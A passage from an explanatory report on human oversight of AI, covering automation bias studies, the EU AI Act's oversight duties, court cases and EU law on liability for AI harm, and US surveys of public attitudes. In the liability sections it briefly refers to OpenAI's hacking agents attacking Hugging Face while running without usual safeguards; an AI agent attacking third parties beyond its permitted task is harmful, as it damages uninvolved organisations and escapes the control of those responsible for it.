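Kulveit and colleagues also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions. This works only if the overseers notice when the AI is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Someone with this bias may follow bad advice, or may overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

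An experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the US public with cadets at the military academy at West Point. The researchers randomly varied the suggestions people received so that some were wrong. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. A human overseer can therefore also make a decision worse by overruling a machine. The experiment did not test whether people would miss a problem that the AI failed to mention.

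*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier ones) in which faulty decision aids made a wrong clinical judgment 26% more likely. Doctors who would otherwise get 20 cases in 100 wrong, for example, would get about 25 wrong. The analysis covered only a small amount of research, on tasks such as reading heart traces and giving drugs.

Experts doing their own jobs seem less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of this bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine had online workers do tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks that matched their real work, the evidence was much weaker or absent. But experiments are usually much shorter than jobs, and an official who approves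 hundreds of correct recommendations a week may eventually stop checking for errors.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act takes this problem into account by requiring companies to design high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Even once the duties apply, companies cannot guarantee that overseers will pay attention.

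### Who pays when AI causes harm?

Courts have mostly treated AI as a product or service with a person or company behind it. In the best-known case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a man whose grandmother had died that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars.

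Later US cases concern the companies that make the AI. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a judge let a discrimination claim proceed against Workday, whose software screened job applicants, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), another judge let a mother proceed with product liability claims against the maker of a chatbot over her son's suicide. Neither judge decided whether the company was liable.

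Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws denying legal personhood to AI, so a company in those US states cannot avoid a claim by arguing, as Air Canada did, that its chatbot is responsible. The laws do not settle whether the developer, the company using the system or its user should pay. *How to Count AIs* discusses a different approach, a type of company called an "A-corp" through which AI agents could be held liable. It acknowledges the objection that successful A-corps would accumulate resources and might eventually control much of the economy.

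The EU has revised its Product Liability Directive to cover software, including AI. Manufacturers have to pay for harm from a defective product even if they were not at fault, and this now includes psychological harm, according to Inside Privacy. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* adds that companies will have to disclose more evidence and that courts can presume some things that victims would otherwise have to prove. These changes matter for learned systems because a victim would find it almost impossible to show which weights caused the harm.

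Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that go on sale from that date. In June 2026, only about a third of member states had draft laws, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* also found that many countries were making little progress and that differences between them were emerging.

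### Responsibility for an act nobody predicted

The law has dealt with unpredictable behaviour before. A person is negligent if they fail to take reasonable care against a kind of harm they should have foreseen, even if they could not have foreseen exactly how it would happen. OpenAI did not predict that its agents would attack Hugging Face, but a court could still ask whether a company that runs thousands of hacking agents without its usual safeguards should have foreseen that some of them would hack someone.

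Strict liability goes further, because it applies even when no one was careless. In many legal systems, someone who keeps a tiger must pay if it hurts a visitor, however good the fence was. The reasoning is that the keeper, not the visitor, chose to create the danger, and the keeper can buy insurance. Employers are similarly liable for many things their employees do at work, including some the employer has forbidden. A legislature could apply either rule to AI agents without deciding whether the agents have intentions.

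The EU directive does not go this far. A manufacturer can generally escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Its own ignorance is not a defence, and member states can restrict the defence that does exist. The directive also compensates only individuals and applies to products on the market, so it would not help Hugging Face, a company attacked mostly by agents using an unreleased model. Hugging Face would have to rely on other law, such as negligence.

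These rules can close much of the "responsibility gap" described by writers on meaningful human control, at least financially. The law can decide who pays even if no one person understood both the system and its likely effects. But compensation works best when a victim can identify the harm and who caused it. If a thousand employers each use AI to replace a few workers, and each system works as intended, there may be no defect and nobody to sue.

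### How much control do people think they have?

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 61% of Americans said they wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, and 57% said they had little or none, according to The Verge Today's *Pew research Americans want AI out of their personal lives*. The AP-NORC question was instead about whether the government should keep AI under human control.

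In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked people about their feelings rather than about control. It asked whether, overall, "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned and only 9% more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and has hardly changed since. The survey ended on 28 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, so it does not show how the public reacted to the attack.

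People have continued to grow more pessimistic about work. In the same survey, 71% thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024, while 5% expected more. The majority may be wrong, as many people were about earlier machines. But if they are right, many of them will lose the influence that comes from other people needing their work, which is the kind Kulveit and colleagues think matters most.
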